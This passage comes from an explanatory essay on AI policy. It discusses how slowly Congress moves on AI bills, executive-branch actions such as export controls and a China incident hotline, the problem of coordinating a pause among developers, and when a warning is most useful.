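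Yudkowsky's doubts are better supported on whether proposals become laws. Eleven AI bills passed through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Only one Republican was backing the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, which meant June 2028 even if Congress passed it that month. At Anthropic's doubled pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. The draft's best answer to this problem is that it would let the Commerce Secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately.

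In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison fits Congress better than the executive branch, because officials have responded quickly except where they needed a new law. In June, the executive branch used existing export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

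None of this shows that the actions are enough. Yudkowsky argued that if one group of developers became frightened and stopped, somebody else would carry on. Many of the signatories see the same danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company or country was willing to stop by itself, and concluded that they must slow down together. The signatories think governments might be able to arrange this, but Yudkowsky has little faith in how governments react under pressure.

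Acting on a warning too early can also be wasteful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes an extra year or two would be far more valuable now. If he is right, a warning is most useful after AI becomes capable enough to study and before it becomes too capable to control. Governments can lengthen that period by preparing their response in advance. Discussing the letter's request, Song argued that nobody can safely invent a way to pace AI in the middle of a crisis. A government that already had the legal powers and technical tools might respond in weeks instead of years, so even a late warning could leave enough time to act.
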